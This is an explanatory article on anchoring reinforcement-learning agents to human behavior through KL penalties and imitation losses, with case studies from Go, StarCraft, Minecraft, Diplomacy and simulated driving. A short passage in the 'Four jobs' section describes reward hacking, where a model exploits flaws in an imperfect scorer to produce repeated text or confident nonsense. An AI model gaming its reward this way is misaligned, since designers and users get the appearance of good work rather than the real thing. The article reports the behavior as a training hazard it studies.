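# When anchoring an AI agent to human behavior stops helping

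## What it means to anchor an agent to human behavior

Many AI agents learn in two stages. Engineers first train a model to copy recorded human behavior, then let it practice and adjust it toward whatever earns reward. An *anchor* is any training technique that keeps the agent close to the human recordings, or to a model built from them, during the practice stage. Anchors are common in game-playing programs, robots, driving systems and language models. They help an unskilled agent because people already know how to do the task. Once the agent does the task better than those people, the anchor may hold it back, or it may still protect something that the reward doesn't measure.

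### Policies, rewards and clones

A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to pick actions. It assigns a probability to each action in each situation. Textbooks such as Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) write the probability of taking action a in situation s as π(a|s), where π is the policy. A *reward* is a number that scores what the agent did. It may reflect a win, an item collected in a game, or a mark from a model that stands in for human judges. *Reinforcement learning* is learning from these scores by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a reward, and the training algorithm raises the probability of actions that led to more reward.

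*Behavioral cloning* trains a model, without any reward, to predict what the people in the recordings, the *demonstrators*, did in each situation. The cloned StarCraft II player in *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) learned this way. For each recorded moment, the training loss was the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the human player's action, so training raised that probability. Language models learn from text in roughly the same way, predicting words instead of game commands.

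An agent that only copies human behavior is rarely good enough. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) note in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* that demonstrations are expensive and often few. The agent has to build on the copied behavior by interacting with its environment, and its designers must decide how far it may depart from that behavior as it learns.

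### Putting a price on distance

The fixed or slowly changing policy that serves as the point of comparison is the *reference policy*. To measure how far the agent has moved from it, researchers mostly use the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler). For an agent's policy P and a reference policy Q,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) · log( P(a) / Q(a) ),

where the sum runs over the possible actions. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Identical policies have a divergence of zero.

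In a board-game position with two legal moves, the human reference might play the popular move 90% of the time and the rare move 10% of the time. If the agent plays each move half the time, its divergence from the reference is 0.5·log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. If the agent plays the rare move 90% of the time, the divergence is about 1.76 nats.

The standard objective combines this measure with the reward:

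maximize: expected reward − β · KL(agent‖reference).

The first term pulls the agent toward whatever scores well. The second subtracts β, the *penalty weight*, for every nat of departure from the reference distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says that β "prices movement away from the reference distribution."

Suppose that the rare move always wins, for a reward of 1, and the popular move always loses, for a reward of 0. An agent that copies the reference plays the rare move 10% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.1, with no penalty. At β = 1, playing each move half the time earns 0.5 but incurs a penalty of 0.51, for a net of −0.01, which is worse than copying. A smaller shift would do better than copying, and the best mixture has an exact formula, which shifts the reference toward high-reward actions. In the same game with β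 = 0.1, playing the rare move 90% of the time earns 0.9 with a penalty of only 0.18, for a net of 0.72.

Language models have far too many possible answers to compute the sum directly. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual shortcut. The agent writes an answer, and both models compute the log-probability of each word fragment in it. The difference between the two totals is an estimate of the divergence, so small differences per fragment add up over a long answer.

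The order of the two policies matters. KL(agent‖reference), the "reverse" direction, is large when the agent often does things that the reference makes unlikely. If the reference gives an action zero probability, the penalty is infinite once the agent gives it any probability, so no amount of reward can justify the action. The penalty for abandoning a human option is much smaller. It is only 0.11 nats for an agent that never plays the rare move in the example. Under the "forward" direction, KL(reference‖agent), the penalty for the same omission is infinite. As *ARMOR* (2026) points out for language models, a reverse penalty therefore does little to stop an agent from collapsing onto a few of the reference's valid lines of reasoning. According to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, the reward, the reference and β jointly determine which policy is optimal,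 so the common description of reverse KL as "mode seeking" and forward KL as "mass covering" is too simple here. With a low β, either direction can favor a policy that concentrates on a single high-reward region.

### The forms an anchor takes

A penalty is only one way to tie an agent to human behavior. The loosest way is to start reinforcement learning from the clone's weights. The agent's behavior is then close to the demonstrators' at first, but no term in the objective pulls it back if it drifts.

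An imitation loss keeps training the agent on the recordings themselves. In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017), researchers trained a simulated 24-joint robot hand on 25 demonstrations per task. They started from a clone, which usually failed at the task, and then added a term to each reinforcement-learning update that raised the probability of the demonstrated actions. They wanted both because the recordings could still help after the agent had learned part of a task. In hammering, for example, the clone could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. OpenAI used a similar method for InstructGPT. Lambert recounts that its developers rewarded the model for assigning high probability to ordinary pretraining text, to recover performance it had lost on older language benchmarks.

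Demonstrations can also go into the pool of experience the agent learns from. Hester and Pietquin (2017) did this for Atari games in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, and added a loss that trains the agent to predict the demonstrator's action. The version in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) discards the agent's oldest experience when the pool fills up but keeps the demonstrations permanently.

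Finally, an anchor can act while the agent is choosing a move. A chess program looks ahead through sequences of moves and has to choose which ones to explore. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, biased that search toward moves that a human clone rates as probable. Such a search approximately solves its own KL-penalized objective, with a tunable constant in place of β. Jacob and colleagues called the clone an "anchor policy" because closeness to it was itself a goal.

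### How human the reference is

A reference cloned from human game play is roughly made of people's choices, as all of this suggests, but a language model's reference often isn't, even when it is described that way.

Lambert writes that the reference for a language model is most often an instruction-tuned model and sometimes an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. The data used to tune the reference may also come from machines. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection says it prepared Beam for reinforcement learning on reasoning and multi-step tasks with examples generated by an earlier version of the model, which the company then filtered for correctness and quality. The language model in *EngGPT2* (2026) was trained in part on a synthetic NVIDIA dataset for which Qwen3 and DeepSeek models wrote questions and worked solutions.

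In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), researchers fine-tuned copies of one model on the same questions, each with answers from a different teacher model. The strongest teacher produced the weakest student, so even the quality of such a reference is hard to judge from its source. The students still gained skill from the teachers' answers. Reinforcement learning on the best student reached 24.6 on the main test, compared with 16.9 without the fine-tuning.

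Human writing still underlies these systems, through the pretraining text and the software repositories from which Reflection built coding exercises. But the "demonstrators" of a current language model are a mixture of people and other models, so a model's closeness to its reference is weak evidence that it behaves like people. Robot demonstrations can also come from other agents. In the robot-hand experiments, people found it hard to demonstrate turning a pen without a sense of touch, so the researchers took the pen demonstrations from an agent they had trained by reinforcement learning.

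### Four jobs

Whether an anchor is worth keeping depends on what it is for. It can do four jobs, and they need not end together.

One purpose of anchoring an agent to human behavior is to supply skill and guide exploration. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) trained an agent to imitate Minecraft play from about 70,000 hours of online video, then rewarded it for each step toward a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a proficient player more than twenty minutes. An agent with random starting weights earned almost nothing and never learned to gather logs reliably. Without imitation, it would have had to find a long chain of actions by chance before it could learn from the later rewards. Anchoring is no longer needed for this purpose once the agent can find the rewarding actions without help. Dong, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Imitation Guidance*, think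 demonstrations can serve this purpose without an imitation objective, which can lower performance in the long run. They used demonstrations only to shape the random noise that makes an agent try new actions, and report up to two to three times the performance of earlier methods on seven simulated control tasks.

Anchoring is also used to keep training stable. Much of reinforcement learning relies on a *critic*, a learned estimate of how much reward an action will lead to, and a critic trained on old data may be badly wrong about unfamiliar situations. In *ANCHOR*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) found that the performance of robot-control agents often collapsed soon after they began to practice without their original data, and that a temporary KL penalty reduced the damage. How long to keep the penalty depends on how good the reference is. The form of the reward also matters. In *KlaskTron-IL*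 (2026), a benchmark built around a table game, agents trained with a sparse reward that counted only goals ended 34% of episodes with their peg in their own goal, compared with 13% when they started from cloned weights. The researchers detected no effect with a more detailed reward. Each condition had only five training runs, and under the sparse reward only the difference in episode length was statistically clear.

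A penalty strong enough to keep training stable can also prevent improvement. *ARMOR* reports that when a language model was trained further without a penalty, its validation results fell at once. A strong penalty prevented the fall but restricted the policy so much that it could no longer explore, and so could not improve. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a similar problem developed more slowly. The penalty helped at first, but as training went on it could come to dominate the loss and shrink the updates.

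The third job is to keep the agent compatible with people. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop. Copies of the car that trained only with one another might settle on an efficient rule of their own, which would be useless or worse among human drivers. However skilled the car becomes, it has to stay compatible with human drivers as long as they are on the road. For a cooperative game, *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) kept the original human clone as the reference throughout, so that the final policy would not drift away from human conventions. Sometimes the conventions concern physical handling. In *From One Hand to Multiple Hands* (2022), a simulated robot hand that had learned from demonstrations opened a door by grasping the handle, while one that had learned from reward alone pressed hard on the handle and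 opened the door by friction.

Finally, anchoring guards against a faulty reward. *Reward hacking* means earning a high measured reward in ways the designers did not want. For example, a model trained too hard against an imperfect scorer may produce repeated text or confident nonsense. A penalty limits how far the agent can move toward such behavior, but it limits good changes just as much. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that the penalty bounds how much the policy changes, "not the direction of that change". A better agent may well need this protection more than a weak one, because an agent that is more skilled at the task can also be better at finding flaws in the scoring.

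### Overtaking and crossover

*Overtaking* is the point at which the agent scores higher than its demonstrators. *Crossover* is the point after which weakening the anchor would improve the agent's results on the measure that matters. People tend to confuse the two. A match against the demonstrators can establish overtaking but not crossover, which requires comparing the agent with another version of itself, trained from that point on with a weaker anchor.

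The robot-hand method gradually fades out the imitation term. This assumes that demonstrated actions are at first at least as good as the agent's own, and that once the agent performs comparably, the term would only bias its learning. That is a sensible guess if the demonstrations are there only to supply skill, but a poor guide when they serve other purposes.

An agent can beat people at one step of a task and still need the anchor to preserve what it copied from them about the next. The best Minecraft agent crafted an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, against 57% for human players with the same goal, and collected diamonds slightly more often than they did. But it crafted a diamond pickaxe in only 2.5% of episodes, against their 12%. This agent trained under a KL penalty that kept it close to its pretrained policy, which it had learned from human play. In a run without the penalty,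 progress stalled after about 100,000 episodes, and the agent obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. The researchers attribute this to the agent forgetting later skills while it practiced early ones, before the later skills had ever earned a reward. Because that run had no penalty from the beginning, the experiment cannot show whether loosening the penalty near the end would have helped.

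Crossover can also come first, because a penalty ties the agent to the clone, and the clone may be worse than the people it imitates. Jacob and colleagues cite Maia, a family of chess models that each clone players in one rating band. The weakest models seem to outplay the players they imitate, probably because averaging over many players cancels out individual players' blunders. The strongest, a clone of players rated 1900 to 1999, falls hundreds of rating points short of them. Clones can fail more abruptly outside the recorded situations. Rudner and colleagues found that common types of clone make more confident predictions far from the demonstrations, where those predictions are worst, and a KL penalty then heavily penalizes the agent for deviating from them.

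An agent anchored closely to the strongest Maia model, a clone of human chess play, would benefit from a looser anchor long before it surpassed any human player. Adding search to that model, which let it depart somewhat from the clone, raised its accuracy at predicting the moves of 1900-rated players from 53.2% to 54.3%. With the weakest anchor that Jacob and colleagues tried, accuracy fell to 52.4%, below that of the clone alone. Across chess and Go, some anchor strengths produced programs that won more than 90% of games against the raw clone and still predicted human moves better than it did.

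## Finding out whether human data supplies skill: Go and StarCraft

Researchers can test directly whether human data supplies skill by training one agent with the data and another without it, giving both the same amount of practice, and comparing them. If the agent without human data catches up, the data only saved time. If it never learns to play, the data supplied something the agent couldn't find alone, at least with that much practice. The AI company DeepMind ran this kind of comparison for the board game Go in 2016 and 2017 and for the video game StarCraft II in 2019, and the results differed between the two games.

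### Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. Both see the whole board. Silver, Huang and colleagues introduced AlphaGo in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016). It was the first program to beat a professional at the full game without a handicap. They first trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it predicted the human player's move 57% of the time. They then trained a copy of that network by reinforcement learning, in games against its own earlier versions. Human play influenced the copy only through its starting weights. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original network.

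AlphaGo used its networks to guide a search. At each step the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + u(s,a), where u(s,a) is proportional to P(s,a) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Q is the average result the search has found for move a in position s, N is the number of times the search has tried that move, and P is the probability a network gives it. The second term works as an anchor, as in Jacob and colleagues' chess program, and its effect on a move weakens each time the search tries that move.

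Silver and colleagues tried both networks as the source of P. AlphaGo was stronger with the human-trained network, even though that network usually lost to the self-trained one when they played without search. Silver and colleagues presumed, plausibly, that this was because people pick "a diverse beam of promising moves", while reinforcement learning looks for the single best one. A search needs several good candidates to check, and a network that puts nearly all its probability on one move offers few. For judging who was ahead in a position, though, AlphaGo did better with an evaluator based on the stronger, self-trained network.

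The clone's advantage as a guide to search depended on how its rival had learned. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights and used no human games. For every move it played against itself, it ran a search of 1,600 simulations. The researchers then trained the network to match how often the search had chosen each move, and to predict the winner. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so the network had a stronger player to learn from throughout training. The training procedure also added variety by putting random noise into the move probabilities at the start of each search. For the first 30 moves of a game, it sampled moves according to how often the search had chosen them, instead of always playing the most frequent one. A network trained this way learns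 a spread of candidate moves, which is probably why it no longer needed human games to provide one.

For comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design on human games. It started out stronger than the self-play program and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-play program beat it within the first 24 hours of training. Agreement with experts was therefore no longer a good measure of strength. After 72 hours, the self-play program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. During training it rediscovered standard human corner sequences, and later came to prefer variations that nobody had known.

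That experiment compared pure copying with pure self-play, so it doesn't show whether an agent that will practice anyway should start from human games. The closest evidence is a match between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm and network design as Zero but started from a network trained on human games. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, and Zero beat it 89–11. Master also relied on hand-designed input features and an older way of evaluating positions, so the human start may not have caused the loss. The match does show that self-play could produce whatever skill the human games had supplied, and more.

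### StarCraft

StarCraft II players gather resources, build an army and try to destroy all the opponent's buildings, in real time and with much of the map hidden. DeepMind's agent, AlphaStar, placed above 99.8% of ranked human players. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe three uses of human data in AlphaStar's training.

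They first trained a clone on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, fine-tuned it on 16,000 wins by much stronger players, and started reinforcement learning from its weights. Throughout reinforcement learning, they kept a KL penalty toward the clone. Finally, they gave the agent a statistic, z, that summarizes the strategy in one human game. It lists the first 20 buildings and units in order, and the kinds of units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the game. In some training games the agent earned extra reward for following a randomly drawn z, for example by using a build order that needed few edits to match the human one. In others it chose its own strategy, as it did in its rated games against people.

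The researchers tested these uses by adding them one at a time. They measured strength in Elo, a rating in which a larger gap between two players means the stronger one wins more often, and gave a rating of zero to a bot that never acts.

| Player | Test Elo |
|---|---|
| Agent trained without human data | 149 |
| Built-in "Very Easy" bot | 418 |
| Built-in "Elite" bot | 603 |
| Clone, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
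| Reinforcement learning from the clone's weights | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and z | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent ended up far below the easiest built-in opponent. More surprisingly, the penalty for moving away from the clone helped the agent surpass it. Reinforcement learning from the clone's weights gained only 84 points over the clone, and adding the penalty gained another 380, for a total of 464.

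That reference was much weaker than the final agents. On the public server, the clones for StarCraft's three playable races had an average rating of 3,699, while the final agents were rated between 5,835 and 6,275. AlphaStar had also passed most of the players in the recordings, but it was only about level with the best of them, the players rated above 6,200 whose games were used for fine-tuning.

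Vinyals and colleagues say the penalty helps because exploration is difficult. Suppose an agent has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will at first use them badly and lose more often, so the reward pushes it back to ground units. It would learn that aircraft are worth having only if it built them and used them skillfully over thousands of steps, which won't happen by chance. An agent that starts from human play can already use aircraft, but it can lose the skill. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's blog post on the project, explains that some strategies are easier to improve than others, so the agent concentrates on those, and the neglected ones then look worse and worse. The penalty kept the agent trying human strategies for long enough to improve them. It didn't force the agent to play like a person, and Diego Schwimer, a professional player, described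 its strategies and style as entirely its own.

The experiment has limits. It used one map and one match-up, Protoss against Protoss, with training capped at 10 billion steps and without the specialized opponents that the full system trained against. The test opponents also owed something to human data, since they were agents from AlphaStar's own training, some of them following strategies the researchers had picked by hand. An agent that knew human openings may have had an edge against them for that reason alone. That can't explain a score of 149, which is the score of an agent that barely learned to play, but it may account for part of the gain from the penalty and z. (Fit with human partners and opponents matters more still in the negotiation game Diplomacy.)

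The results support keeping an anchor well after the agent has overtaken its clone, if exploration still limits progress. But as in the Minecraft experiment, no run dropped the penalty partway through, so the results don't show that it was still useful on the last day of training.

### What made the difference

A large number of possibilities can't by itself make human data necessary, because even Go has far too many to explore exhaustively. Go has about 250 legal moves per position and lasts about 150 moves, which gives roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, possible sequences. StarCraft is larger still, since AlphaStar had roughly 10²⁶ possible choices at each step and took thousands of actions per game.

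How easily an agent gets useful results by chance probably matters more. In AlphaGo Zero's training, even a game between two random players produced a winner, because the training stopped overlong games and scored the board. Even the worst games therefore carried some information about which moves help. Winning at StarCraft by destroying every enemy building takes a long run of coordinated actions, which random play is unlikely to produce. Go is also easier to search. AlphaGo Zero knew the rules and saw the whole board, so it could look ahead and find better moves than its network proposed. AlphaStar didn't search, and could learn how good a strategy was only by playing it.

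A small experiment in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) varied the difficulty of exploration while holding the strategy fixed. It added a grid to two simple card games, Kuhn poker and Goofspiel. To make a choice, the agent had to walk across the grid to the right square, with no steps to spare, or forfeit the game. The experiment compared ordinary self-play with self-play that started some or all of its games from positions in recorded games. The recordings came from a scripted player that walked perfectly and chose its actions at random.

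In the versions without walking, the recordings made little difference. With walks of 20 steps, ordinary self-play learned essentially nothing in Goofspiel, while agents that started from recorded positions kept improving. So data from a player with no strategic sense was useful once exploration became hard. As in Dong and colleagues' control tasks, the data helped without any imitation of the recorded actions. But in games with hidden information, starting in the middle can mislead an agent about what its opponent is likely to hold. In a game Lanier and colleagues designed to expose this problem, agents that always started from recorded positions settled on a flawed strategy. Mixing in full games and telling the agent which kind it was playing largely fixed this. The games were tiny and the data wasn't human, so the results support the mechanism but give little indication of how large the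 effect would be in a game like StarCraft.

### Superhuman play without human data

StarCraft also differs from Go in having hidden information, but later work on Stratego showed that hidden information doesn't make human data necessary. In Stratego, a board wargame, players arrange their pieces in secret and can't see the identities of their opponent's pieces. DeepMind (2022) reported that its self-play agent DeepNash ranked in the all-time top three on the largest online Stratego platform. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presented an agent that played far better than the best humans and cost a few thousand dollars. Earlier efforts that cost millions had not reached that level.

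Agents for real-time strategy games relied on human help for longer. OpenAI's agent for the team game Dota 2 reached superhuman play in 2019 without demonstrations, but its hand-designed rewards encoded human knowledge. The most informative case since then is Generals.io, because the same researcher built agents for it both with and without human data. In this game, two players spread their armies across a grid of up to 23×23 cells, most of it hidden, and each tries to capture the other's base, called the general.

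Straka (2026), in *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, explains that the first agent needed human games because an untrained agent moves at random and almost never captures a general on a full-size board, which leaves it with almost no wins to learn from. Straka therefore trained the agent to imitate strong players, using 16,320 of their games. This agent reached roughly the top 150 of the public rankings. It then reached the top 25 through reinforcement learning, with extra rewards for holding land and armies and a pool of its past versions to play against.

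Straka then rewrote the simulator, increasing its speed from about 3,500 game steps per second to about 50 million. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a new agent trained on this simulator from random weights, with no demonstrations and no reward except for winning or losing. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It also beat the earlier agent 22–1, and its one loss was due to a connection failure.

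Straka credits the abundance of experience, which made the earlier aids unnecessary. Even with that much experience, training directly on full-size boards still didn't work, for the same reason as before. Straka and colleagues had to start with the two generals only 2 to 6 cells apart, where a random player can win by accident, and move them apart in stages to the full 17 to 28 cells. The agent advanced once it won at least 60% of its test games against a random opponent. This curriculum, a series of practice tasks ordered from easy to hard, filled the role that human replays had for the first agent. The researchers also tried anchoring the new agent to simple heuristic policies, but this didn't improve it.

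The two agents show that the need for human data depends on how much training the agent gets. The new agent trained on 260 billion steps, 26 times the cap in the AlphaStar experiment, for a much simpler game. AlphaStar's score of 149 measures what self-play found within that cap, and is a poor guide to what it could find with today's simulators and a good curriculum. The 22–1 result doesn't show that human data had held the first agent back, because the new agent also had a different network and vastly more practice, and none of the reported comparisons started it from a clone.

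Before running a full comparison, a developer can let an untrained agent play and count how often it earns any reward. If it almost never does, it will need demonstrations, a curriculum or something else to get started. But an agent that earns reward more often later in training may still need the anchor. AlphaStar's clone could already win games on the first day of reinforcement learning, but it gained only 84 points without the penalty.

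## Finding out whether human data supplies conventions: Diplomacy and driving

An agent can have all the skill a task requires and still do badly with people, because they expect it to behave differently. Human data may help such an agent by supplying *conventions*, the shared habits that let people anticipate one another. Researchers can test for this much as they test for skill, by training agents with and without human data. But they have to test the agents with people or good stand-ins for them, because testing with other agents can lead to the opposite conclusion.

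### When practice against copies is enough

In two-player *zero-sum* games such as chess and Go, one player's gain is the other's loss. Self-play in these games aims for an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent. If the game favors neither side, a player using it won't lose on average. An agent that finds such a strategy by playing against copies of itself therefore has the same guarantee against humans, however strangely they play.

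The guarantee fails when players gain by coordinating, as drivers do at a four-way stop, because several rules may work equally well as long as everyone follows the same one. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) treat a convention as one of several equilibria in a coordination game. They trained groups of ten simulated cars on a grid in 20 runs. The cars learned to drive on the left in some runs and on the right in others. A car earned high rewards among the cars it had trained with, but lower rewards among cars that drove on the other side. More training wouldn't have fixed this, since neither group was making a mistake.

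Many conventions can work. In another of their games, a speaker had to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach, using any of 20 symbols. That allows 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 codes, and speakers and listeners from separately trained pairs couldn't understand each other.

A little data can be enough to pick out the right convention. In the traffic game, Lerer and Peysakhovich added an imitation loss on 20 recorded actions, two for each car. This steered self-play toward the side of the road used by the group the agent would join. Training on those 20 actions alone didn't produce a competent driver, so the data supplied a convention but very little skill. The recordings came from other trained agents, though, and people are less consistent.

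### Diplomacy without human data

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. All players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A player can hardly win without help from others. One player's army can support another's attack, but the support only counts if it exactly matches the attacker's order. In the *no-press* version, which most researchers use, players can't talk, so allies have to guess each other's orders from earlier moves. If nobody wins outright, the players split the score in proportion to the square of the number of centers each holds. Seven equally good players would each average 14.3% of the score.

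Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA without any human data. They first tried a two-player version, France against Austria, with the same map and kinds of orders. Over 26 games against top human players of that version, DORA averaged 78%, after a statistical adjustment to reduce the effect of luck. Its method could evidently find strong play in a game with more than 10²⁰ possible actions per turn.

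With seven players, an agent's score depended on who the other players were. A single DORA playing with six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent built on human games, scored 11.0%, less than an equal share. A single SearchBot playing with six DORAs scored only 1.1%. A lack of skill can't be the whole explanation, because when Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA a second time from a different random starting point, a single agent from either run scored only between 3% and 8% when playing with six from the other.

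The researchers also applied the same training method to networks that had first learned from human games. The best version scored 36.3% against six SearchBots but only 3.2% against six DORAs. To get that result, they had to stop training early and keep using the original human-trained network to propose moves, which is itself a kind of anchor.

### How piKL uses human play

Jacob and colleagues put the anchor into the search that the agent runs before each move. Their algorithm, piKL, gives every player i the utility

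Uᵢ = uᵢ − β · KL(πᵢ‖τᵢ),

where uᵢ is the player's expected score, πᵢ is the player's policy for the current turn, and τᵢ is a clone of human play. This is the usual penalized objective, but piKL applies it to all seven players, so the agent also assumes that its opponents stay fairly close to human behavior.

On each turn, the program first asks a human-trained network for up to 30 likely actions for each player. An action here is a complete set of orders for that player's units. It then simulates the turn many times. In each round, every player draws an action from their current policy, and a second network estimates how good the resulting position is for each of them. From these estimates the program updates Q(a), the average score that action a would have earned against the other players' choices so far. It then gives each player a new policy,

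π(a) ∝ exp( (Q(a) + β log τ(a)) / (κ + β) ),

and starts the next round. The number κ is large at first, which stops the policies from overreacting to a few samples, and shrinks as the rounds go on. Once κ is close to zero, π(a) is proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/β). In other words, the search multiplies the human probability of each action by a factor that grows with its score.

Suppose the clone chooses one set of orders 90% of the time and a second set 10% of the time, and the second set would earn five percentage points more of the score. piKL chooses the second set about 15% of the time at β = 0.1 and about 94% of the time at β = 0.01.

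Jacob and colleagues tested this against six copies of the clone. With β = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as well as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much. With β = 0.001, it beat an unanchored search by roughly 5% in score and 6% in prediction. A mild anchor therefore made the agent stronger, presumably because the search modeled the other players more realistically. But those players were copies of the anchor, which made them unusually easy for piKL to predict.

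A single β has to serve both for modeling other players and for choosing the agent's own moves. A high value models other players realistically, but an agent trying to win should respond well to human play, not simply reproduce it. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) separates the two uses in a variant called DiL-piKL. In every simulated round, each player draws a β at random from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, so some players stay close to the clone and others mostly pursue score. The agent chooses its real move with β = 0.0001, which hardly restrains it, but the other simulated players still respond to it as they would to anyone else. On the first turn, the agent uses β = 0.01 instead, so that its openings are more varied and look more like human ones.

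The researchers then built this search into DORA's self-play training, using the same human clone as the reference throughout. They trained two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus. Diplodocus-Low used β values of 0.0001 and 0.1 during training, and Diplodocus-High used 0.01 and 0.1.

### Two hundred games with people

Bakhtin and colleagues tested the agents in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent. Players were anonymous, and the people knew that one player was an agent but not which one. Besides DORA and the two versions of Diplodocus, the tournament included BRBot, which had learned the best response to the human clone. In training, its own play was not anchored, and the other six players followed the clone.

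| Agent | Use of human data | Average score | Rank by Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Anchored self-play | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Anchored self-play | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to the clone | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

Each agent played 50 games, and the ranks are among the 43 players, human or AI, who played at least five games. The margins are one standard error. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that these margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. The 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is more convincing because it is nearly three times its standard error. A larger set of games among agents, most of which were built on human play, gave the same order with margins of only one point. The two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%, BRBot 18% and DORA 13%.

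Three expert players also reviewed games from the tournament without knowing which agent had played them. All three picked one of the Diplodocus agents as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which. One called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another "very weak". They agreed more about DORA. One wrote that it seemed to misjudge what people would likely do and didn't allow for vindictiveness, and another complained that it attacked too many players at once. But the experts also found obvious tactical blunders, so DORA's low score probably reflects some missing skill as well as missing conventions.

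Starting from human play wasn't enough to keep the conventions. Bakhtin and colleagues followed several agents through training and checked how often each agent's top-ranked order matched the one a person had given. DORA and an unanchored agent that started from the human clone both moved further from human play as training went on, and both did far worse than Diplodocus-High when playing with six human-like agents. Diplodocus-High raised its score a great deal while still predicting human moves well. Without an anchor, self-play doesn't reward an agent for keeping a human convention if another one works equally well with its copies.

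### Half an hour of human driving

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured how much human driving data an anchor needs. They trained simulated cars by self-play for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, on nine-second traffic scenes from the company Waymo. A car received a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, but no reward for driving normally.

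Training also penalized the anchored cars for moving away from a clone of human driving, with β fixed at 0.075. Cornelisse and colleagues used the forward direction, KL(clone‖agent), which mainly penalizes an agent for giving up things that people do. They trained separate clones on between 10 minutes and 30 hours of data, all from people driving Waymo's own vehicles by hand. They tested the agents on 10,000 new scenes, once among copies of themselves and once among recorded human traffic.

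| Driving data behind the anchor | Success, human traffic | Any collision, human traffic | At-fault collision, human traffic | Off the road, human traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 96.7% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 94.1% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 96.8% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 97.3% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 97.6% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

An agent succeeds if it reaches its destination without colliding or leaving the road. When agents drove among copies of themselves, anchors fitted to at least 30 minutes of human data lowered the collision rate from 1.0% to 0.2% or less. When they drove among recorded human drivers, the same anchors cut at-fault collisions by about two thirds. The remaining collisions were also milder, with 2% of an anchored agent's at-fault collisions changing the car's velocity by more than 15 miles per hour, compared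 with 23% without an anchor.

However, anchored cars left the road about twice as often. If collisions of any kind and off-road events count equally, the 30-minute anchor raised the success rate only from 96.7% to 96.8%. That anchor is clearly better only if hitting another car is considered worse than crossing the edge of the road. With only 10 minutes of data, even the overall collision rate rose, from 2.7% to 3.9%.

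Part of that rise may come from the test. Recorded cars follow their original paths whatever the agent does, so they can hit it from behind. Cornelisse and colleagues report at-fault collisions separately, counting only those in which the agent was moving toward a vehicle in front of it. The 10-minute anchor reduced at-fault collisions, while other collisions rose from 0.6% to 2.5%. Anchored cars in general drove more slowly, taking an average of 6.4 seconds to finish a scene instead of 3.8, and traffic that can't brake is more likely to hit a slower car. Real drivers would avoid some of these collisions, but they might also react badly to an agent in ways that don't appear in a recording.

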